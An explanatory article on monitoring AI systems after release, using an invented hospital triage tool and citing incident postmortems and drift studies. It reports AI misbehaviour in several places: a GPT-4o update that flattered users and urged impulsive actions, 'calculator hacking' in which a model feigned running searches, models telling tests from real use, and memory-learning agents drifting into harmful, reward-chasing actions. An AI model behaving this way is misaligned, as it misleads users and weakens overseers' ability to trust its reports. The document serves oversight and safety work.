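# Post-release monitoring plans for AI systems: what to measure, how often, who is responsible and when to act

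## What a monitoring plan is and what it contains

A monitoring plan for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a document that sets out what people will measure once the system is in use, how often they will review the results, who is responsible, and which results require someone to act. Organisations write these plans for predictive models (such as programs that score loan applicants), products built on large language models, and agents, which are language-model systems that take actions such as sending messages or editing files. The plan applies from release until the organisation withdraws the system.

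Few AI systems in medicine come with a monitoring plan. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

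The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to its own users. The baseline is the system's measured performance at release, which people compare with later results. Drift is any change over time from that baseline in the system, its inputs or its results. Measuring performance requires ground truth, which is the correct answer for a case, and someone has to establish it independently of the system.

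### The four parts

A monitoring plan specifies what to measure, how often, who is responsible and when to act. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes writing an AI agent's operating rules in a form that software can read. It includes an example policy for an agent that takes in patients and sorts them by urgency, with a line for each of these four parts.

Its metrics include "escalation precision", the fraction of the agent's escalations that clinicians later judge warranted, with a target of 0.9 over 30 days. A second target is a median of 15 minutes for a clinician to receive and review a case. Both are concrete enough to compute, but the agent's failures to escalate urgent patients could go undetected, because they don't affect escalation precision and may not affect the median.

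The cadence is a review every 14 days. If reviews happen only on schedule, a fault that begins the day after one runs for 13 days before anyone checks. The clinical template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore adds extra reviews to the scheduled weekly or monthly ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update.

Ownership in the example policy falls to a clinical governance board. A board can review figures every fortnight, but it is an awkward owner for a problem that turns up on a Saturday night, and a plan needs a person with the authority to act between meetings. (For some systems the law settles part of the question of who must monitor.)

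A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges a named person to take a stated action. In the example policy, a backout plan starts if the agent issues a diagnosis or prescription on its own, or triages a patient without their vital signs. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations that run AI systems, describes a "runbook" that would accompany such a trigger. It sets out the owner, the steps for assessing the problem, and how to return to an earlier version (rollback) or do the work without the system (fallback). Writing this down beforehand matters because people can easily explain away a bad result once they see it, especially if they wanted the system in the first place.

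### The triage assistant

The triage assistant and all its figures are invented as an example. A hospital group receives 2,000 messages a day from patients. Its tool, built on a vendor's language model, sorts each message into urgent or routine so that staff can read the urgent ones first. The vendor is the provider of the model. The hospital group is the deployer, and it is also a provider of the layer it built.

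Of the 2,000 messages, 100 (5%) are truly urgent and 1,900 are routine. At release, the tool catches 95% of the urgent messages, so it finds 95 and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 5% of the routine messages, which gives 0.05 × 1,900 = 95 false flags.

| Messages per day | Flagged as urgent | Left unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Truly routine | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
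| Total | 190 | 1,810 | 2,000 |

The tool wrongly flags only one routine message in twenty, but routine messages outnumber urgent ones 19 to 1, so half of all flags are false. Staff discover the false flags quickly because they read flagged messages first. The 5 missed urgent messages are among 1,810 unflagged ones, or one in 362, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

These rates are the baseline. If the tool drifts until it catches only 90% of urgent messages, the misses double from 5 a day to 10, but the number of flags falls only from 190 to 185, which is less than the ordinary day-to-day variation. Nobody would notice the drift from the flag count, so someone has to check whether messages the tool labeled routine were actually urgent.

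Real tools do worse than the triage assistant in this example. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested thirteen configurations, including three frontier language models, on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians independently labelled each message and found a hazard in 8.2% of them. No tool or combination of tools caught 80% of the hazards while also clearing 80% of the harmless messages. The best-balanced single tool caught 59.4% of the hazards and cleared 59.2% of the harmless messages. One workflow caught 93.9% of the hazards, close to the triage assistant's rate, but it sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician, compared with 95 for the triage assistant. The patients in the sample visited emergency departments unusually often, and tools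 may perform better in other populations. Still, a hospital writing a real plan should expect a worse baseline than the triage assistant's.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Most testing before release takes place in controlled settings, where the cases differ from those in real use. Basu and colleagues also had a set of 41 scenarios written by physicians. Colloquialisms appeared in 19.5% of the scripted messages and 59.1% of the real ones. Hazards made up 65.9% of the scripted set, about eight times their share in real traffic. The difference in hazards alone is enough to make test results misleading. If a tool had the triage assistant's error rates, about 97% of its flags would be correct on a test set with the scripted share of hazards, compared with 50% at the hospital.

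A model can also perform worse when people use it than when it is tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios. Some had help from a language model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but only a test with real users would show whether they are.

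A model can also give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that researchers sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks the most probable next word, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The main cause is server load. A server groups incoming requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This can slightly change a sum, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally probable words. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also identifies the number and version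 of the graphics processors as causes. Engineers can remove the effect of load with modified software, which made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly. A hospital that reaches the model through a vendor's servers cannot control this, so a model that answers a borderline message correctly in testing may answer the same message differently later.

Testing before release also cannot anticipate every use of a system, or every behaviour that a changing population of users will bring out. It is "finite by design", in the words of *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting psychological risk in chatbot conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made perhaps the most serious attempt to close this gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a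 user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted misbehaviour in the replies and compared the count with what happened after release. On the categories where both this method and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts applied, they looked at types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The new method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual prompts. It also avoided a known weakness of conventional tests, which models can easily recognise as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

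Even so, the researchers' forecast was 21 times too low for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the released model produced 35.2. They attributed most of that error to differences between their simulation and the live service, which better engineering may remove. Other limits will remain, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, and usage shifts with the seasons, world events and new tools. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more over a single model's release than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's standing instructions complicate that comparison. Williams and colleagues rerun the same measurements on live traffic after release to check the forecast.

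### Evaluation, audit and uptime checks

An evaluation before release informs the decision whether to release the system and provides a baseline for monitoring. Monitoring is needed after release because the vendor may update the model and the patients' messages will change.

The distinction between monitoring and auditing is less clear. Participants in workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025 asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the open questions. A workable distinction is that the people running a system monitor it continually and act on what they find, while an auditor, usually from outside, examines at intervals whether they did so properly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains interview questions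 for such an assessor, including who monitors the system, which risk thresholds are in place and what would cause a shutdown. An organisation with a monitoring plan can answer these questions by providing the plan.

A monitoring plan should include uptime checks among many other measures, because they establish only whether a service responds and how fast. If the triage assistant began labelling every message as routine, it would still respond at its usual speed and pass every uptime check. Even with other automated checks in place, people still need to report many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

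### What NIST found

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues (March 2026), is the broadest survey of the field so far. The team drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, then held three online workshops between April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium, who criticised the draft. Meanwhile, the reading list grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. From these, the team arrived at six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column below applies them to the triage assistant.

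| Category | NIST's question | Something the hospital could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of urgent messages flagged |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Time from a message's arrival to its label |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often staff overrule a flag, and why |
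| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Messages worded to force an urgent label |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether logs hold patient data longer than the rules allow |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of patients come to wait longer than others |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and they are most useful for checking whether a plan has left anything out. Many hospitals measure only the first two rows. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the published literature, which the team thinks may be a sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

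Another finding is that trusted methods and standards are lacking for all four parts of a monitoring plan. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Participants asked how often to monitor and whether "continuous" really meant continuous. They also asked who should do the monitoring and who had to fix any problems it revealed. They wanted thresholds for deviation from a baseline, and said it was unclear what should happen after someone detected an anomaly.

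Rao and colleagues' study is evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it did not test any monitoring method. Its workshop quotations come from notes rather than recordings, and its literature search stopped in June 2025. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still named the absence of standard monitoring requirements as a significant gap. They read the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that about half included a dedicated process for responding to incidents, though the level of detail varied widely. They propose closer monitoring of riskier systems, written tolerances for false alarms and missed problems, and a review of the thresholds on a regular schedule and after every major change to the system. They leave the actual numbers to whoever writes the plan.

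## How the released system itself changes

A hospital's triage assistant can change over a year even if the hospital does not alter it, because each patient's message passes through components that other people control and change for their own reasons. The vendor may replace the model with a new version or move the old one to new servers. Someone may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each message. The tool can pass its uptime checks throughout, since they only test whether it is running.

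| Component | How a change could reach the triage assistant | What the uptime check registers |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | The vendor points the model name in the hospital's software at a newer version | A label at the usual speed |
| Serving hardware and software | Engineers reroute traffic, and some messages land on wrongly configured servers | A normal-looking label, which may be wrong |
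| System prompt | The supplier of a product built on the model adds a line asking for shorter answers | A shorter answer, often a faster one |
| Safety filter | The vendor tightens the filter, and the model declines to discuss overdoses | A refusal, which counts as a response |
| Retrieval data | A department rewrites a guideline that the tool looks up before labelling a message | A successful search |
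| Connected tools | The patient-records system starts leaving the medication field blank | A successful request |
| Agent's stored memory | The tool saves notes on past cases and reads them before new ones | Nothing unusual |

### Vendor updates

Vendor updates can change how a released system behaves. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked without editing fell from 52% to 10%. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those changes may be random, but the rest include corrected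 errors and new ones, which largely cancel out in an average. A triage tool's catch rate could likewise stay at 95% while the tool starts missing a different kind of patient.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the first version of the study measured the models' behaviour and gave little evidence about their ability. The June model had wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running, and nobody had checked whether the code inside was correct. The study had also used only prime numbers to test whether the models could identify primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite".

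The revised study supports much of this. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of GPT-4's programs that worked rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. They also added composite numbers to the test, and the June model called 98.7% of the numbers in this mixed set composite. The March model still scored 84% on the same set, which seems to contradict the critics. The results probably differ because the critics left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of the composites in the study's range are even and therefore easy to spot.

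A change in output format can do a deployer as much damage as a loss of ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. If the hospital's software looks for the word "urgent" and the updated model writes a sentence instead, the software may fail to flag urgent messages even though the model has judged them correctly. Counting unreadable outputs separately from wrong ones would show whether the model's format or its ability has changed.

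### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company had to withdraw. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

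The cause lay in training. OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was handled, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

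Before release, the new version generally scored well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

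OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and users' feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full update was live for roughly three to four days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

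The response was fast, but the metric was poorly chosen. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then to clear it for release, and flattery earns approval. The hospital could make the same mistake by asking staff to rate the triage assistant. A busy nurse would like a version that flags fewer messages, but that version might also miss more urgent patients. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when quantitative results are good.

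### The same model on faulty servers

A system's answers can get worse even when the model itself has not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the servers that run the company's Claude models.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted many more, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. The error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud and less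 than 0.0004% of those made through Google's. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September.

On 25 August a misconfiguration reached servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

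New code for choosing the next token, deployed at about the same time, exposed a bug in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and with certain batch sizes the bug made that method return completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had solved the underlying problem. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September, then later did the same for two other models that the bug may have affected.

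Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the benchmark task, and partly because the scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. Users began complaining in early August, and the company opened its investigation late that month. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's entry on the company's public status page, reported that engineers had found the root causes.

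If the routing error had affected 0.8% of the triage assistant's messages, 16 of the day's 2,000 would have gone to the wrong servers, and on average fewer than one of those would have been urgent. If the wrong servers caught only half of the urgent messages they received, the expected number of misses would have risen from 5 a day to 5.4. Over the 24 days before the load-balancing change, that adds up to eight or nine more missed patients, too few to see in a daily figure. If the error had affected 16% of messages all day, misses would have risen to about 12 a day. Anthropic's remedies included using more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the live servers, where a routing error can show up.

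### Changes to the product around the model

A comparable postmortem that Anthropic published in April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected customers who used Claude Code or built their own agents with Anthropic's development kit, but not those who called the model directly through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends requests to another.

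On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. It told users in the product, but most of them kept the new default, and the company restored the old one on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March engineers shipped a change that was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working without its record of why it had made its earlier choices. The engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt included an instruction to give shorter answers.

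The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Many employees were also using different builds from the public. Weeks of testing had not revealed the prompt line's effect. Engineers found it only when they removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

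A user with saved records could see that something had changed. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. The postmortem does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms match closely. A hospital that logs the triage assistant's inputs and outputs could make a similar comparison without waiting for the vendor.

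Vendors can also lose control of their system prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered instructions. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

### Filters, documents and tools

Outsiders usually have to infer a change in a safety filter from refusals. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and Chen and colleagues suspected a stronger safety layer. GPT-4's response rate on opinion-poll questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. The vendor and most of its customers may want stricter behaviour, but a general-purpose filter might also catch patients' messages to hospitals about overdoses and self-harm. If the hospital's software treats every output other than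 "urgent" as routine, a refusal puts the patient at the back of the queue.

The documents that a system looks up and adds to the prompt (retrieval data) often belong to someone outside the team that runs the system. If a clinic shortens its guidance on chest pain, the system will use the new text on the next message, but the clinic has no reason to think of the edit as a software release. Unless the log records which version of a document the model received, nobody can later tell whether the model or the guidance caused a wrong label.

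A system connected to other tools depends on exact formats. Chen and colleagues ran a question-answering agent that searched Wikipedia. It gave exactly the expected answer only 1.2% of the time with GPT-4's March version and 37.8% of the time with the June version. The March version had sometimes found the right answer but had not written it in the form the surrounding software required. An update to that software could cause the same mismatch.

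Some agents also fetch new tools for themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the requests. With an explicit instruction to check for safety first, that rate rose to 69.0%, but nearly a third still got through.

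### Agents that change through their own memory

An agent with stored memory can change while its model, prompt and tools stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and record the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those notes. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, although nobody had put anything malicious into its memory. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

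The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. Given this history, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose a highly rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the history. In one medical case, earlier patients had given good ratings to reassurance and deep breathing, and the agent offered the same to a patient who had been shot. The researchers designed these cases to elicit harmful actions, so the 60% does not estimate how often this would happen in practice. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of risk, includes a milder medical example in which an agent stores a user's remark that caffeine relieves headaches and later treats it as established knowledge.

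The review schedule should account for how quickly an agent can change. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then abruptly became unsafe. Between that test and the next, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. This is a single simulated run with a small test, but it suggests that several good reviews in a row offer little assurance about an agent that learns from each case. Telling agents to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves cut the average rate of harmful choices in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. For the triage assistant, the simplest protection is to store no memory between patients.

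### Detecting silent changes behind an API

Deployers need not rely on vendors to announce changes. Before choosing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" once an hour, ask for one token in reply, and record these log probabilities. Because server load and hardware make the values wobble, the researchers average each token's value over 24 requests and compare it with the average over the 24 before. Their statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

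S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Here n is the number of tokens, and a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. They report a change only when S exceeds 1.0 and is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean.

Over more than four months, researchers watched 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with openly published weights, which customers might have expected to stay the same. None has a confirmed cause. Of the providers the researchers contacted, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but they require log probabilities,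 and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They look for prompts on which the model's two most probable first tokens are tied. At temperature 0, an unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change tends to break the tie. To find these prompts, they send many short inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. Three later samples of one prompt are not enough to detect a change, because an unchanged model returns the same token all three times 25% of the time (2 × (1/2)³). The researchers used five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

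The study found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. The host's public changelog explains one of them. On 29 January, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and receiving the new one. The method found no suitable prompts at low cost for about a quarter of the endpoints, and it fails where a provider hides the start of the model's reasoning. The study also left out expensive endpoints. *You've Changed* (2025) offers an alternative that works on ordinary text. It compares samples from different dates with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

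These methods detect that a model has changed, but the deployer still has to find out whether it now sorts messages better or worse. They can also miss faults that affect only some requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a window of 24 hourly probes would have included a misrouted probe less than a fifth of the time, and a single odd reading would barely have moved the average.

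### What fixing a version protects against

Many vendors let a customer "pin" a version by naming a dated release of the model, which the vendor keeps serving after newer ones appear. Pinning protects the deployer against deliberate updates. An application pinned to GPT-4's March 2023 version would have kept receiving usable code in June, and the hospital's baseline would still apply to the model the hospital was using.

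Pinning a model version does not prevent server faults. In 2025, such faults at Anthropic degraded answers from models whose names and weights had stayed the same. Pinning also does not cover changes to the product around the model. Claude Code users could have kept the same model throughout March 2026 and still received less reasoning. Where a separate company hosts the model, whether the name still leads to the same version depends on the host's redirects. The hospital can close some of these gaps by writing its own system prompt, setting the reasoning effort explicitly, and keeping dated copies of the documents that the tool retrieves. Running an open-weight model on its own machines would also give it control of the serving software, but it would then have to maintain that software.

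Fixed versions also expire. AI as Normal Technology criticized OpenAI for keeping old versions available for only a few months in 2023. Each time a version expires, the hospital must move to a new model and test again. Until then, the deployer keeps the old version's weaknesses as well as its strengths. When Chen and colleagues put their sensitive questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, GPT-4's March version answered 78% of them and the June version answered 31%.

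## How inputs, users and outcomes change around the system

The triage assistant's error rate could rise even if the hospital could keep every component unchanged, because patients, medicine and staff would still change. Researchers describe these changes using x for what the system receives (here a patient's message) and y for the correct answer (urgent or routine). P(x) is how often each kind of message arrives, P(y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(y given x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given kind of message.

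*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) defines three types of shift. For a system that labels a hospital's messages as urgent or not urgent, x is the message and y is the correct label. In an input shift, P(x) changes, meaning the hospital receives different kinds of messages. In a label shift, P(y) changes, meaning urgent messages become more or less common. In a concept shift, P(y given x) changes, meaning the same message now needs a different label.

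### How a frozen model gets worse

Suppose the hospital group takes over a clinic, and a fifth of all messages now come from patients who write in another language. If the tool catches only 80% of the urgent messages in that language, this input shift raises misses from 5 a day to 8.

In a flu wave, the share of urgent messages might double from 5% to 10%. The tool would still catch 95% of them, but it would miss 10 a day. In a quiet summer, when only 2.5% of messages are urgent, it would miss two or three a day, but two-thirds of its flags would be false, compared with half when 5% are urgent.

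A concept shift would occur if a regulator warned that a mild rash can be the first sign of a dangerous reaction to a common drug. Ten messages a day that used to be routine would now be urgent, but the tool would keep labelling nearly all of them routine.

| Situation | Urgent messages per day | Missed | Catch rate | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 100 | 5 | 95% | 190 |
| New clinic (input shift) | 100 | 8 | 92% | 187 |
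| Flu wave (urgent messages more common) | 200 | 10 | 95% | 280 |
| Drug warning (concept shift) | 110 | 14.5 | 87% | 190 |

The catch rate does not change during the flu wave. The drug warning does the most damage, but the number of flags does not change after it.

Some input shifts do no harm. If the patients' app starts adding a greeting to every message, every input changes, but the tool may sort messages as well as before. A rise in requests for repeat prescriptions, which are easy to recognise, would lower its average error. Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. A flu wave makes urgent messages more common, brings more messages about fever, and makes a given message about breathlessness more likely to be urgent.

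Monitoring only the inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, demonstrates this with artificial shifts in ten datasets. On nine of them, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points while an input-only monitor detected almost nothing. Changes in how common each outcome was barely affected accuracy, but the monitor detected them wherever they altered the inputs enough.

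Once ground truth arrives, an analyst can work out how much each type of shift contributed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) both divide a change in average error into a part due to the mix of cases and a part due to the correct answers. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

Change in error = Σ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] × e₀(x) + Σ P₁(x) × [e₁(x) − e₀(x)]

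Here 0 marks the time of release, 1 marks the present, and e(x) is the error rate on messages of kind x. Suppose that at release 10% of messages concern medication, and the tool gets 14% of those and 4% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is 5%. A year later, 20% of messages concern medication and the tool gets 20% of those wrong, while its error rate on the rest is still 4%. The overall rate is now 7.2%. Of the 2.2-point rise, 1.0 point comes from the larger share of medication messages, on which the tool already made more errors. The other 1.2 points come from the higher error rate on medication messages, so someone should check whether a guideline or drug warning has changed.

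The calculation works only for kinds of messages that appear in both periods. An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore looks for subgroups with large losses, after an expert has decided the smallest group and the smallest loss worth pursuing.

### Evidence on ageing models

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested how the accuracy of four common types of predictive model changes after training. They paired each type with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs. In each simulation they picked a random date, trained the model on the preceding year, tested it on later data, and divided its squared error by its error at the time of training. They left out datasets with abrupt changes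 and models that performed poorly at the start, and still observed degradation in 91% of pairs.

The researchers do not state how large a rise in error they counted as degradation. Many of the pairs are also closely related, because 26 of the 32 datasets come from 15 airports and 11 company shares. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) warns against reading the 91% as the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade.

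The models that Vela and colleagues tested aged in different ways. Some stayed accurate for several years. On one weather dataset, a neural network did well for a year and then failed abruptly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Errors on flight and hospital-wait data rose and fell with the seasons, although the original data had no visible yearly cycle. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is distinct from data drift. But a frozen model's average error can change only if the distribution of inputs, or of outcomes for given inputs, changes. Their results are therefore better evidence that harmful changes in the data can be too subtle to notice.

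A well-known hospital failure is weaker evidence of model ageing than it may seem. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a model from Epic, a supplier of patient-record software, that was designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Using data from 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, they measured the model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. The AUROC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers called this "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

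Epic had developed the model on patients at three other health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). It had also defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Because the hospital, the years and the definition all changed at once, the Michigan study shows that a vendor's figure may not hold at a new site, but it cannot show that the model got worse over time. The site alone could make a large difference. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the same original version at four health systems, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

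Following the model at the same hospitals gives better evidence of change over time. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The team did not measure accuracy. The extra alerts may have been right, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but nurses still had to deal with them.

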